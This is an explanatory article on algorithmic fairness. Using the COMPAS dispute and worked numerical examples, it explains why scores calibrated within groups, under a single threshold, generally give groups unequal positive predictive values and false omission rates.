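# Calibration and predictive value parity: why common fairness interventions leave group predictive values unequal

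## Risk scores, thresholds and predictive values

Calibration and predictive value parity are two conditions that researchers in algorithmic fairness use to judge whether a statistical prediction treats groups of people alike. Calibration requires predicted probabilities to match actual outcomes within each group. If a lender's model gives some borrowers a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of those borrowers in each group should repay. Predictive value parity applies to the lender's decisions. The share of approved borrowers who repay should be the same in every group, and so should the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, point out that even a perfectly calibrated score generally yields unequal predictive values across groups when a decision-maker applies a single threshold. Several standard methods for making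 decisions fairer tend to push those values further apart.

### From score to decision

A risk score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates a person's chance of some outcome, such as repaying a loan, finishing a degree or being arrested again. A score of 0.7 means that about 70% of the people who receive it will have the outcome, but it does not identify which of them will. Many scores in everyday use do not strictly fit this definition. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height but which doctors can use as a rough measure of diabetes risk.

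Most decisions are yes or no, so the decision-maker has to convert the score into one of two answers. The usual way is to set a threshold and flag everyone whose score is at or above it. Being flagged can be good or bad for the person. It can lead to a loan, a university place or jail, depending on the setting.

The best threshold depends on how much is lost with each kind of mistake. Let *a* be the loss from flagging someone who turns out not to have the outcome, and *b* the loss from passing over someone who does. For a person whose chance of the outcome is *p*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *a* from flagging and *p* × *b* from passing over, so flagging is better when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a bank approves applicants based on their chance of repaying, and loses four times as much on a default as it forgoes by turning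 away a good customer, the threshold is 0.8.

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, derive the same rule in terms of gains and losses. The rule does not depend on group membership, so a decision-maker who has accurate probabilities and cares only about the total gain or loss will apply one threshold to everybody.

### Four kinds of result, two ways of dividing

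Once the outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four categories. True positives are people who were flagged and have the outcome, and false positives are people who were flagged but don't have it. False negatives are people who were not flagged but have the outcome, and true negatives are people who were not flagged and don't have it. "Positive" does not imply that the outcome is good. In lending the outcome is usually repayment, while in criminal justice it is a new arrest.

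Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, use an invented example with 60 loan applicants in an orange group and 40 in a blue group. They specify whether each applicant would repay a loan. A real lender rarely knows this, because it doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays (true positive) | 28 | 8 |
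| Approved, defaults (false positive) | 8 | 4 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negative) | 12 | 12 |
| Refused, would have defaulted (true negative) | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The base rate and the selection rate describe each group without measuring the rule's errors. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, which is 67% in the orange group (40 of 60) and 50% in the blue group (20 of 40). The selection rate is the share of a group that the rule flags, which is 60% in the orange group and 30% in the blue group.

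One way to measure errors is to group people by their actual outcome. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the rule flags. The lender approves 28 of the 40 orange repayers (70%) and 8 of the 20 blue repayers (40%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the rule flags. The lender approves 8 of the 20 orange defaulters (40%) and 4 of the 20 blue defaulters (20%). Garg and colleagues swap the two false positive rates in their text, but their table gives the figures above.

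The other way is to start from the decision. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The lender approves 36 orange applicants and 28 of them repay, so the PPV is 78%. In the blue group, 8 of the 12 approved applicants repay, so the PPV is 67%. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of unflagged people who have the outcome. Among refused applicants, 12 of 24 in the orange group (50%) and 12 of 28 in the blue group (43%) would have repaid.

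Both sets of figures use the same people but different denominators. The eight orange defaulters who got loans are 40% of orange defaulters and 22% of approved orange applicants. Both percentages are correct, but they are not interchangeable. The true positive rate is relevant to an applicant who would repay, because it is the chance that someone like her gets a loan. The loan officer doesn't yet know who will repay, only whom the model has flagged, so the PPV and the FOR are the relevant figures for her.

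### Three families of criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of fairness between groups. Most belong to one of three families, usually called independence, separation and sufficiency (Benger and Ligett).

Independence, better known as demographic parity, requires equal selection rates across groups, regardless of outcomes. Separation requires that, among people with the same outcome, the decision not depend on group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, a condition that *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced as equalised odds. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that requires only equal true positive rates. Sufficiency requires that, among people with the same score or decision, the outcome not depend on group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal PPVs and equal FORs, so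 predictive value parity is a form of sufficiency.

The loan example fails all three criteria. A model that predicted every outcome correctly would pass two of them, with a true positive rate and a PPV of 100% in both groups. It would still fail demographic parity, because it would approve 67% of the orange group and 50% of the blue group. Real models make mistakes, and when base rates also differ between groups, the criteria conflict except in special cases.

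### The COMPAS dispute

That conflict became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool used in American courts. It rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its maker, then called Northpointe, based the scores on 137 questions, none of which asks about race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that described judges citing the scores at sentencing and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

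ProPublica's companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the numbers. The reporters obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and searched court records for new arrests within two years. They counted people who scored 5 or more as flagged, because Northpointe labelled scores of 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The table shows their counts and the rates calculated from them.

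| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, re-arrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not re-arrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, re-arrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not re-arrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| FOR | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its complaint on the tool's error rates. Among defendants who were not re-arrested, the tool had flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were re-arrested, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants as low risk. Raising the threshold to 8 reduced the false positive rates to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but increased the ratio between them.

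Northpointe rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica* and in a longer technical paper. Its defence rested on the predictive values. Flagged black and white defendants were about equally likely to be re-arrested, so a judge would learn the same thing from the label in either case. The company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently.

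In its published reply, ProPublica agreed that about 60% of flagged defendants in both groups had gone on to reoffend, but stood by its finding. It argued that the equal figures reflect the judge's perspective, not that of a defendant wrongly labeled a future criminal. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly told the reporters that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

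The reply also mislabels two false positive rates. It gives 45% and 23% as the shares of *higher-risk* black and white defendants whom the tool had misclassified, but those figures are shares of the black and white defendants who were not re-arrested. Among defendants whom the tool had flagged as higher risk, 37% of the black group and 41% of the white group were not re-arrested, so the share was higher for white defendants.

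The predictive values were close but not equal. In ProPublica's counts, the PPVs differ by four percentage points and the FORs by six, with black defendants higher on both. The counts also have a flaw that neither side noticed at the time. Two years of records did not yet exist for people scored after 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters dropped the people in this group who had not been re-arrested but kept the 998 who had, which inflated the base rate.

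Removing them lowers the base rates to 43% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants. The PPVs become 55% and 49%, and the FORs become 27% and 22%. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who were not re-arrested. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction, while Northpointe's finding of near-equality in PPV becomes a little weaker.

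The same data showed a wider gap between men and women, which drew far less attention. By ProPublica's estimate, 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 47.5% of women with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County was not using it.

The racial gap is different. In *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, Camp (2025) compared re-arrest rates at each of the ten scores in ProPublica's data. The rates were roughly the same for black and white defendants, so a given score meant roughly the same thing in both groups. However, the score distributions differed, with white defendants concentrated at the low scores.

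### A running example

COMPAS is an awkward example to reason from because its scores are ranks from 1 to 10, they are only approximately calibrated, and the outcome is arrest, which depends on policing as well as on what people do. An invented example avoids these problems.

In a simple example, groups A and B are the same size, and each person has one of four risk scores. The score is exactly calibrated in both groups. In each group, 20% of the people who score 0.2 have the outcome, and the other three scores also match the outcome rates of the people who receive them. The groups differ only in their score distributions, meaning the share of members at each value.

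| Score | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 10% |

Because the score is calibrated, each group's base rate is simply its average score:

- Group A: 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.60
- Group B: 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.38

So 60% of group A and 38% of group B have the outcome. The decision-maker considers false positives and false negatives equally bad, and so sets the threshold at 0.5 for everyone. This flags the people with scores of 0.6 and 0.8, who make up 70% of group A and 30% of group B. Because the score is accurate and the threshold is the same for everyone, any difference between the groups' PPVs or FORs must come from how each group's members are distributed over the four scores.

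## What calibration within groups and predictive value parity each require

Calibration within groups is a condition on a score, while predictive value parity is a condition on a decision. Let *Y* = 1 if a person has the outcome and *Y* = 0 if not. Let *S* be the person's risk score and *A* the person's group, and let *R* = 1 if the decision rule flags the person and *R* = 0 if not. P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) is the share of people scoring *s* who have the outcome.

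### Conditions on the score

A score is calibrated within groups if, for every group *a* and every score *s* that occurs in that group,

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*) = *s*.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) states that, among people given a probability *z* of having the outcome, a fraction *z* of the men and a fraction *z* of the women should have it.

Calibration within groups requires the score to be right in each group, not only in the population as a whole. Suppose 100 men and 100 women score 0.5, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have the outcome. Half of the 200 people have it, as the score predicts, but the score is too low for the men and too high for the women. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe this problem in criminal justice. Among people with comparable records, men generally go on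 to commit violent crimes more often than women do, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted sex-specific tools for this reason.

A weaker condition only compares the groups with each other. For any two groups *a* and *b*, and every score *s*,

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *b*).

Sufficiency applied to the score requires the two groups' outcome frequencies at each score *s* to match each other, but not to match *s*. A scale like that of COMPAS can meet only this weaker condition, because a score of 7 out of 10 is not a probability.

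Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with a second invented example, this time with 100 people in each group.

| Score | Orange group: people (with outcome) | Blue group: people (with outcome) | Frequency in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 (16) | 40 (16) | 40% |
| 0.5 | 20 (10) | 40 (20) | 50% |
| 0.75 | 40 (30) | 20 (15) | 75% |

The score satisfies the weaker condition, sufficiency, because people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. It fails the stricter condition, calibration within groups, because 40% of people with the lowest score, 0.25, have the outcome. Replacing 0.25 with 0.4 makes the score calibrated within groups. Benger and Ligett note that any score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated within groups by relabelling its values in this way.

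The labels still matter to a decision-maker who sets a threshold based on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If that threshold were 0.3, she would pass over the 80 people labelled 0.25 by the original score, although their real chance of the outcome is 40% and she would do better to flag them.

### Conditions on the decision

PPV parity requires P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = 1, *A* = *a*) to be the same for every group *a*. FOR parity requires the same of P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = 0, *A* = *a*). Full predictive value parity requires both. Neither definition uses a score, so the conditions also apply to a decision rule without one, such as a loan officer's own judgement.

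Predictive value parity is also a much less detailed requirement than calibration within groups. With two groups and four shared scores, calibration within groups fixes eight frequencies, one for each score in each group, while PPV parity only requires two averages to be equal.

In the example from Garg and colleagues, a threshold of 0.49 flags 60 people in each group. Of those, 40 in the orange group and 35 in the blue group have the outcome, so the PPVs are 67% and 58%. The FOR is 40% in both groups because everyone below the threshold has the same score, 0.25. The rule satisfies FOR parity but not PPV parity. Relabelling 0.25 as 0.4 makes the score fully calibrated but changes neither result, because the threshold still flags the same people.

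A group's PPV is undefined if the rule flags none of its members, and its FOR is undefined if the rule flags all of them. Formal definitions therefore usually cover only rules that flag some but not all members of each group.

Full parity also constrains how many people the rule can flag. Benger and Ligett use the identity

base rate = selection rate × PPV + (1 − selection rate) × FOR.

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FOR, their selection rates must differ. In the running example, the base rates are 60% in group A and 38% in group B. A rule with a PPV of 65% and a FOR of 30% in both groups would have to flag 86% of group A and 23% of group B.

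### One name for several conditions

Researchers use these names inconsistently, "predictive parity" most of all. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses it to mean equal PPVs at a given threshold. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, do the same for any number of groups. Benger and Ligett also require equal FORs, and acknowledge in a footnote that some authors mean only equal PPVs. DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, start from equal outcome frequencies at every score, which is a condition on the score rather than the decision.

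Citations of Chouldechova have added to the confusion. Her definition of predictive parity covers only people above the threshold. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, credit the term to her but define it for both flagged and unflagged people. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, also cite her for the two-sided version.

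"Well-calibrated" is also used in two senses. Chouldechova calls a score well-calibrated if it meets the weaker condition, while Garg and colleagues reserve "well-calibration" for the stricter one.

| Condition | Names in use |
|---|---|
| At every score, the frequency in each group equals the score | Calibration within groups (*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*); groupwise calibration (Canetti and colleagues); calibration by group (Baer and colleagues); well-calibration (Garg and colleagues) |
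| At every score, the frequency is equal across groups | Calibration (Corbett-Davies and Goel; Garg and colleagues); well-calibrated (Chouldechova); predictive parity, in its basic form (DiCiccio and colleagues) |
| Equal PPVs | Predictive parity (Chouldechova; Zeng and colleagues; Garg and colleagues) |
| Equal PPVs and equal FORs | Predictive parity (Benger and Ligett; Baer and colleagues) |

The difference mattered in the COMPAS dispute. According to Chouldechova, Northpointe defended the tool by citing equal PPVs, while Flores and colleagues, in a separate reply to ProPublica, defended it by citing calibration. Either claim could have been true without the other.

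Some published guidance treats calibration within groups and predictive value parity as the same claim. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) wrote *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* to help practitioners choose a fairness measure. They write that calibration aims for equal positive and negative predictive values, and that developers can achieve it by aligning FORs and false discovery rates (one minus the PPV). Their example of a calibrated model gives counts of true and false positives and negatives for men and women, but no scores. They also explain Northpointe's defence by saying that predictive parity ensured that risk scores corresponded to probabilities of reoffending.

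A counterexample shows why this is wrong. Suppose a rule flags everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.8, and half of the flagged people in each group have each score. In one group, 60% of the people who score 0.6 and 80% of those who score 0.8 have the outcome, which matches the scores. In the other group, the rates are 50% and 90%. The PPV is 70% in both groups, even though each score corresponds to a different outcome rate in each group. If the FORs were also equal, a developer who followed the guide could wrongly conclude that the score is calibrated.

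*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) uses "predictive parity" in another sense, for decisions with more than two possible results, such as credit tiers or hospital triage levels. It requires that, for every class *k*, the share of people assigned to *k* who actually belong to it be the same in every group. The paper treats each combination of attributes, such as race and sex, as a separate group and measures unfairness by the largest gap between any two groups in any class.

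For a yes-or-no decision, this is equivalent to full predictive value parity, so it is stricter than the equal-PPV definition it extends. With three or more classes it is weaker than sufficiency, because it depends only on how often predictions are right. Suppose that in each group, 80% of the patients a triage model labels "urgent" are in fact urgent. The other 20% could be emergencies in one group and routine cases in the other, and the model would still meet the definition.

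### When the conditions coincide

Calibration and predictive value parity are the same when the score has only two values and each value leads to a different decision. If everyone scores either 0.7 or 0.3 and the rule flags those with 0.7, calibration within groups means a PPV of 70% and an FOR of 30% in every group.

Garg and colleagues describe the binary case with scores of 0 and 1, which works only for predictive value parity. Calibration within groups would require everyone who scores 1 to have the outcome and no one who scores 0 to have it, so the model would have to be perfect.

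The two values must also be the same in both groups. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* contains an example where they differ. Each group has 50 people, and 40 in the first group and 10 in the second have the outcome. A classifier flags 42 people in the first group and 18 in the second, including everyone with the outcome, so the PPVs are 40/42 (95%) and 10/18 (56%). If every flagged person receives their group's PPV as a score and everyone else receives 0, the score is perfectly calibrated within groups and has two values in each, but the PPVs still differ by about 40 percentage points.

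When a score can take more than two values, a single threshold still guarantees PPV parity if it flags only people with the highest value and that value occurs in every group. Canetti and colleagues prove this for calibrated scores whose values are the same in all groups. They also construct a score for which every other single threshold fails to equalise the PPVs.

The running example shows how limited the guarantee is. A threshold of 0.8 flags only people with the top score, so the PPV is 80% in both groups, but 47% of the unflagged people in group A and 33% in group B have the outcome. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 leaves only the people who score 0.2 unflagged. The FOR is then 20% in both groups, but the PPV is 64% in group A and 56% in group B.

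Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021), describe a closer relation under the heading "Calibration almost implies PPV parity". The derivation also requires scores above the threshold to have the same distribution in every group. When they don't, the flagged people in one group are on average riskier than those in another, even though each score is accurate.

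### Hard cases

Calibration within groups does not require a score to be informative. In the running example, a forecaster could give everyone in group A a score of 0.60 and everyone in group B a score of 0.38. Each score equals the group's base rate, so the scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish between members of the same group. A threshold of 0.5 would flag all of group A and none of group B.

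Group-specific rules don't equalize the PPVs here. However a rule uses this score to choose whom to flag, on average 60% of the people it flags in group A will have the outcome, compared with 38% in group B. Canetti and colleagues use this construction to prove that no general method can turn calibrated scores into decisions with equal PPVs unless it flags nobody in one of the groups.

The score also satisfies sufficiency, but only because it reveals which group a person belongs to, so learning the group adds no information. Baer and colleagues describe an advertiser who predicts whether web users are programmers from their visits to two websites. Under their assumptions about how gender, occupation and browsing relate, the prediction could satisfy sufficiency only by encoding gender perfectly.

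DiCiccio and colleagues raise a related problem with the weaker condition on scores. A lending algorithm that predicts default could score every man below 0.5 and every woman at 0.5 or above. No man would then have the same score as a woman, so there would be no default frequencies to compare at any score, and the condition would hold automatically even if women defaulted less often than men. Comparing PPVs would not reveal the problem either, because a threshold of 0.5 flags every woman and no man, so men have no PPV.

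Calibration within groups does catch this error, because it requires that 60% of the women who score 0.6 default. If only 10% do, relabelling their score as 0.1 would restore calibration, but it would also rank them below many men they previously ranked above. Relabelling is therefore harmless only when it keeps people in the same order. DiCiccio and colleagues' definition also requires that, when members of two groups have different scores, the one with the higher score must not have the lower expected outcome. They need this requirement partly because their repair, which calibrates each group separately, can leave the groups with no scores in common.

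A calibrated score can still be used for redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people because of where they live. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider a bank that wants to limit lending to minority applicants, so it estimates risk from neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants within each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the score is calibrated. The bank can then use it to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas.

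Such a score can pass every test in this section. Suppose, for example, that 80% of minority applicants and 20% of majority applicants live in the riskier of two neighbourhoods. In both groups, half of the applicants from that neighbourhood have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 45% chance. The average is 70%, so the bank gives them all a score of 0.7. Everyone in the other neighbourhood has a 90% chance and scores 0.9. The bank approves applicants who score at least 0.8. The table compares this score with one that uses each applicant's own chance of repaying.

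| | Minority applicants | Majority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood score: approved | 20% | 80% |
| Neighbourhood score: PPV | 90% | 90% |
| Neighbourhood score: FOR | 70% | 70% |
| Individual score: approved | 60% | 90% |
| Individual score: PPV | 93% | 91% |
| Individual score: FOR | 45% | 45% |

The neighbourhood score has two shared values, so it satisfies both calibration within groups and full predictive value parity. The individual score triples the approval rate for minority applicants and makes fewer mistakes in both groups, but it violates PPV parity. A bank that judged the two scores by their predictive values alone would prefer the neighbourhood score, even though using it amounts to redlining.

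Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that inexperienced designers can cause the same thing by unintentionally leaving out important predictors. The omission can also benefit a group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes a decision-maker who ignores information that would distinguish among white defendants. White and black defendants the algorithm labels "average risk" both reoffend 20% of the time, so the label is calibrated.

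Suppose that half of the white defendants have a 10% risk and half a 30% risk, and that the court detains anyone whose score is 25% or more. If the court gives all white defendants a score of 20%, their average risk, it detains none of them. If it scores black defendants individually, it detains those with a 30% risk. An auditor could not tell that anything was wrong from the groups, scores, decisions and outcomes alone. She would also need to know what information the court had left out.

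## Why one threshold on a calibrated score gives groups different predictive values

If a score is calibrated within groups and a decision-maker flags everyone who scores at least *t*, a group's positive predictive value (PPV) is the average score of its flagged members. Its false omission rate (FOR) is the average score of the rest. These averages usually differ between groups because the groups have different score distributions.

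### Predictive values as average scores

The formula takes only a few steps to derive. The PPV of group *g* is P(*Y* = 1 | *S* ≥ *t*, *A* = *g*). Sorting the flagged people by score turns this into a sum over all scores *s* that are at least *t*:

PPV = Σ P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *g*) × P(*S* = *s* | *S* ≥ *t*, *A* = *g*).

The left-hand factor is the outcome frequency among members who score *s*. The right-hand factor is the share of the group's flagged members who have that score. Calibration within groups means that the left-hand factor equals *s*, so

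PPV = Σ *s* × P(*S* = *s* | *S* ≥ *t*, *A* = *g*) = E[*S* | *S* ≥ *t*, *A* = *g*],

where E stands for the average. The same steps for people below the threshold give FOR = E[*S* | *S* < *t*, *A* = *g*].

In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 flags the people who score 0.6 or 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.8) / 0.70 = 71.4% | (0.20 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.8) / 0.30 = 66.7% |
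| FOR | (0.10 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.4) / 0.30 = 33.3% | (0.50 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.4) / 0.70 = 25.7% |

The PPVs differ by almost five percentage points and the FORs by almost eight.

Canetti and colleagues prove the formula for any rule that uses only the score and the person's group, including rules with group-specific thresholds and rules that decide some cases at random. It can fail when the decision-maker also uses other information, as a judge may do after reading a score. Suppose that half of the loan applicants who score 0.6 have a 50% chance of repaying and half have a 70% chance. A loan officer who can tell them apart might approve only the second half. Of the people she approves at that score, 70% will repay, rather than the 60% implied by the calibrated score.

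Applying a threshold to a score preserves the other two families of criteria. If scores have the same distribution in both groups, equal shares of the groups lie above any threshold, so the decisions satisfy demographic parity. If scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, any threshold gives the groups equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Benger and Ligett point out that sufficiency is the exception, because a threshold on a score that satisfies it can give the groups different predictive values.

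Predictive values can differ because sufficiency only compares people with the same score, while a threshold puts people with different scores into one category, and the mix of scores in that category can vary by group. In the running example, once someone's score is known, her group adds no information about her chance of the outcome. The groups are the same size and 70% of all flagged people have the outcome, so a person known only to have been flagged has a 70% chance. That chance is 71.4% if she is also known to be in group A, and 66.7% if she is known to be in group B. Canetti and colleagues describe this as a loss of information that differs between the groups, which makes group membership relevant again after the decision.

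### How large the gap can be

When a score is calibrated within each group, a group's PPV is the average score of its members at or above the threshold *t*, and its FOR is the average score of those below it. Every group therefore has a PPV of at least *t* and a FOR below *t*, as Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) note in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*. With a threshold of 0.8, all PPVs lie between 80% and 100%, so they differ by at most 20 percentage points. The FORs can lie anywhere from 0% to just under 80%.

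The range of scores narrows these limits further. In the running example, everyone above the threshold of 0.5 scores either 0.6 or 0.8 and everyone below it scores either 0.2 or 0.4, so neither gap can exceed 20 percentage points, however each group is distributed across those scores.

Reich and Vijaykumar also prove the converse. For any decision rule with a PPV of at least *t* and a FOR below *t* in each group, giving flagged people their group's PPV as a score and unflagged people their group's FOR produces a score that is calibrated within groups. A threshold of *t* on that score flags the same people as the original rule. Calibration therefore guarantees only that each group's PPV is at least *t* and its FOR is below *t*. A lender could use a perfectly calibrated score and a single threshold of 0.5, and still find that 51% of borrowers repay in one group and 99% in another.

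### Infra-marginality

Researchers who study discrimination call the underlying problem infra-marginality. Marginal people have scores at or just above the threshold, while infra-marginal people have scores well above it. With a single threshold *t* on a calibrated score, marginal people in every group have about the same chance of the outcome, *t*. But the PPV is an average over everyone who was flagged, so it also depends on how many infra-marginal people a group has and how high they score.

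In the running example, the lowest flagged score is 0.6 in both groups. People who score 0.8 make up 57% of the flagged members of group A and 33% of those in group B, which accounts for the whole difference in PPV.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, illustrate the problem with two invented groups of loan applicants whose chances of repaying are distributed differently. The bank lends to every applicant who is at least 50% likely to repay. Among those who get loans, 71% of the blue group and 64% of the red group repay. The rates differ because more of the blue applicants were well above the 50% threshold, which was the same for both groups. Someone using a common test for discrimination, which compares only the repayment rates, might wrongly conclude that the bank had held blue applicants to a higher standard.

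The FOR is sensitive to people far below the threshold in the same way. Camp imagines a county in which police arrest many more black residents for minor offences, which adds low-risk people to the defendants a tool like COMPAS assesses. Camp uses the case to show how false positive rates can change while the tool stays the same, and the FOR changes for a similar reason.

Suppose group A in the running example has 100 members, and 60 more people join it, all with a score of 0.2. Before they join, 30 members are unflagged and 10 of those have the outcome. Afterwards, 90 are unflagged and 22 of those have the outcome, so the FOR falls from 33.3% to 24.4%. Group A now has a lower FOR than group B, although the score, the threshold and the decisions about the original members have not changed. The PPV is still 71.4%, because none of the new members are flagged.

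### Equal base rates do not remove the gap

Two groups can have different predictive values even when they have the same base rate. Groups C and D below illustrate this with the same four calibrated scores and 0.5 threshold as the running example.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Share scoring 0.2 | 40% | 10% |
| Share scoring 0.4 | 10% | 40% |
| Share scoring 0.6 | 10% | 40% |
| Share scoring 0.8 | 40% | 10% |
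| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| PPV | 76% | 64% |
| FOR | 24% | 36% |

The PPVs and the FORs both differ by 12 points. These gaps are larger than in the running example, even though the base rates there are 22 points apart, because the score distinguishes better between members of group C than between members of group D. This could happen if a lender had long credit histories for most of group C but little information about group D, so that most of group D received scores near the average.

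In the running example, group A has both the higher PPV and the higher FOR because its members have higher scores on both sides of the threshold. Group C has the higher PPV but the lower FOR because its scores are further from the threshold in both directions. Flagged members of group C are more likely to have the outcome than flagged members of group D, and unflagged members are less likely to, so both kinds of decision are more accurate for group C. Real groups can differ in both average score and spread, and the two effects on the PPV may reinforce or offset each other.

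### The one threshold that always equalises PPVs

Flagging only people with the top shared score gives the groups equal PPVs because everyone flagged has the same score. Canetti and colleagues also allow the decision-maker to flag a random fraction of the people whose score is exactly at the threshold. When the threshold is the top score, this does not change the PPV, since everyone flagged still has that score.

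A constructed example shows that no other single threshold works in general. It uses a score with ten values that both groups share. One group has equal numbers of people at every value. In the other, the number of people at each value is proportional to the value, so if the scores are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, ten times as many people score 1.0 as score 0.1. The base rates are then 55% and 70%.

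| Lowest flagged score | PPV with equal numbers at each score | PPV with numbers proportional to score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.9 | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

At any threshold, the flagged members of the proportional group are more concentrated at the higher scores, so their average score is higher unless only one score is flagged. Flagging a random fraction of the people at the threshold does not make the averages equal. The result rules out exact equality, but the table shows that the gap can be too small to matter, as when the lowest flagged score is 0.9.

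For a particular pair of groups, other thresholds may happen to give equal PPVs. If 15% of group B in the running example scored 0.6 and 20% scored 0.8, the flagged members of both groups would be split three to four between the two scores, and both PPVs would be 71.4%. Canetti and colleagues prove only that a decision-maker can't rely on such a match when all she knows is that the score is calibrated and takes the same values in every group.

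Similarly, a threshold that leaves only people with the lowest shared score unflagged equalises the FORs, and no other single threshold does so for the ten-value score. In their proof, Canetti and colleagues suggest giving the two groups in the example equal base rates. That is impossible with these distributions, but the result holds without it. The proportional group also has the higher average score among unflagged people. If the lowest flagged score is 0.6, the proportional group's FOR is 37%, compared with 30% in the other group.

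When scores can take any value between 0 and 1, a threshold at the top score no longer guarantees equal PPVs, because almost nobody has a score of exactly 1 and the threshold flags almost no one. Canetti and colleagues show that for some calibrated scores of this kind, no single threshold equalises the groups' PPVs.

The guarantee holds for discrete scores, but the threshold it requires can be too strict to be useful. In the running example, that threshold flags only 40% of group A and 10% of group B. It does not flag anyone who scores 0.6, although most of them have the outcome.

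### Which group has the higher values

In Canetti and colleagues' example, as in many real populations, one group is more heavily represented relative to the other at higher scores. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. It holds when the share of one group's members with a given score, divided by the other group's share, rises with the score. In the running example, the ratio of A's share to B's rises from 0.2 to 1, 1.5 and then 4, so the property holds.

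Camp proves that under this condition, the group with the higher base rate has the higher PPV and the lower negative predictive value at every threshold that flags some but not all members of each group. Its FOR is therefore higher, since the FOR is one minus the negative predictive value, and so is its selection rate. The theorem requires only that the score satisfy sufficiency and that higher scores go with higher outcome frequencies. It doesn't require full calibration within groups, so a scale like that of COMPAS can qualify.

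Looking only at flagged people multiplies group A's share at every flagged score by one constant and group B's by another. If the ratio of A's share to B's rose with the score before, it therefore still rises among flagged people. Flagged members of group A are then more concentrated at the higher scores than those of group B, so they have a higher average score and group A has a higher PPV. The same argument applies to the average score of unflagged people.

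The groups' PPVs are equal in two exceptional cases. In the first, the ratio of one group's members to the other's is the same at every score above the threshold, so the flagged members of both groups have the same mix of scores. In the second, the outcome frequency is the same at every score above the threshold, so the mix doesn't matter. The FORs are equal under the corresponding conditions below the threshold.

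The theorem gives the direction of the gap in predictive values but not its size. Camp also proves that some of the disparities in selection rates and error rates must be at least as large as the disparity in outcome rates. The gap in predictive values has no such minimum, and in the ten-score example it is only 0.3 points.

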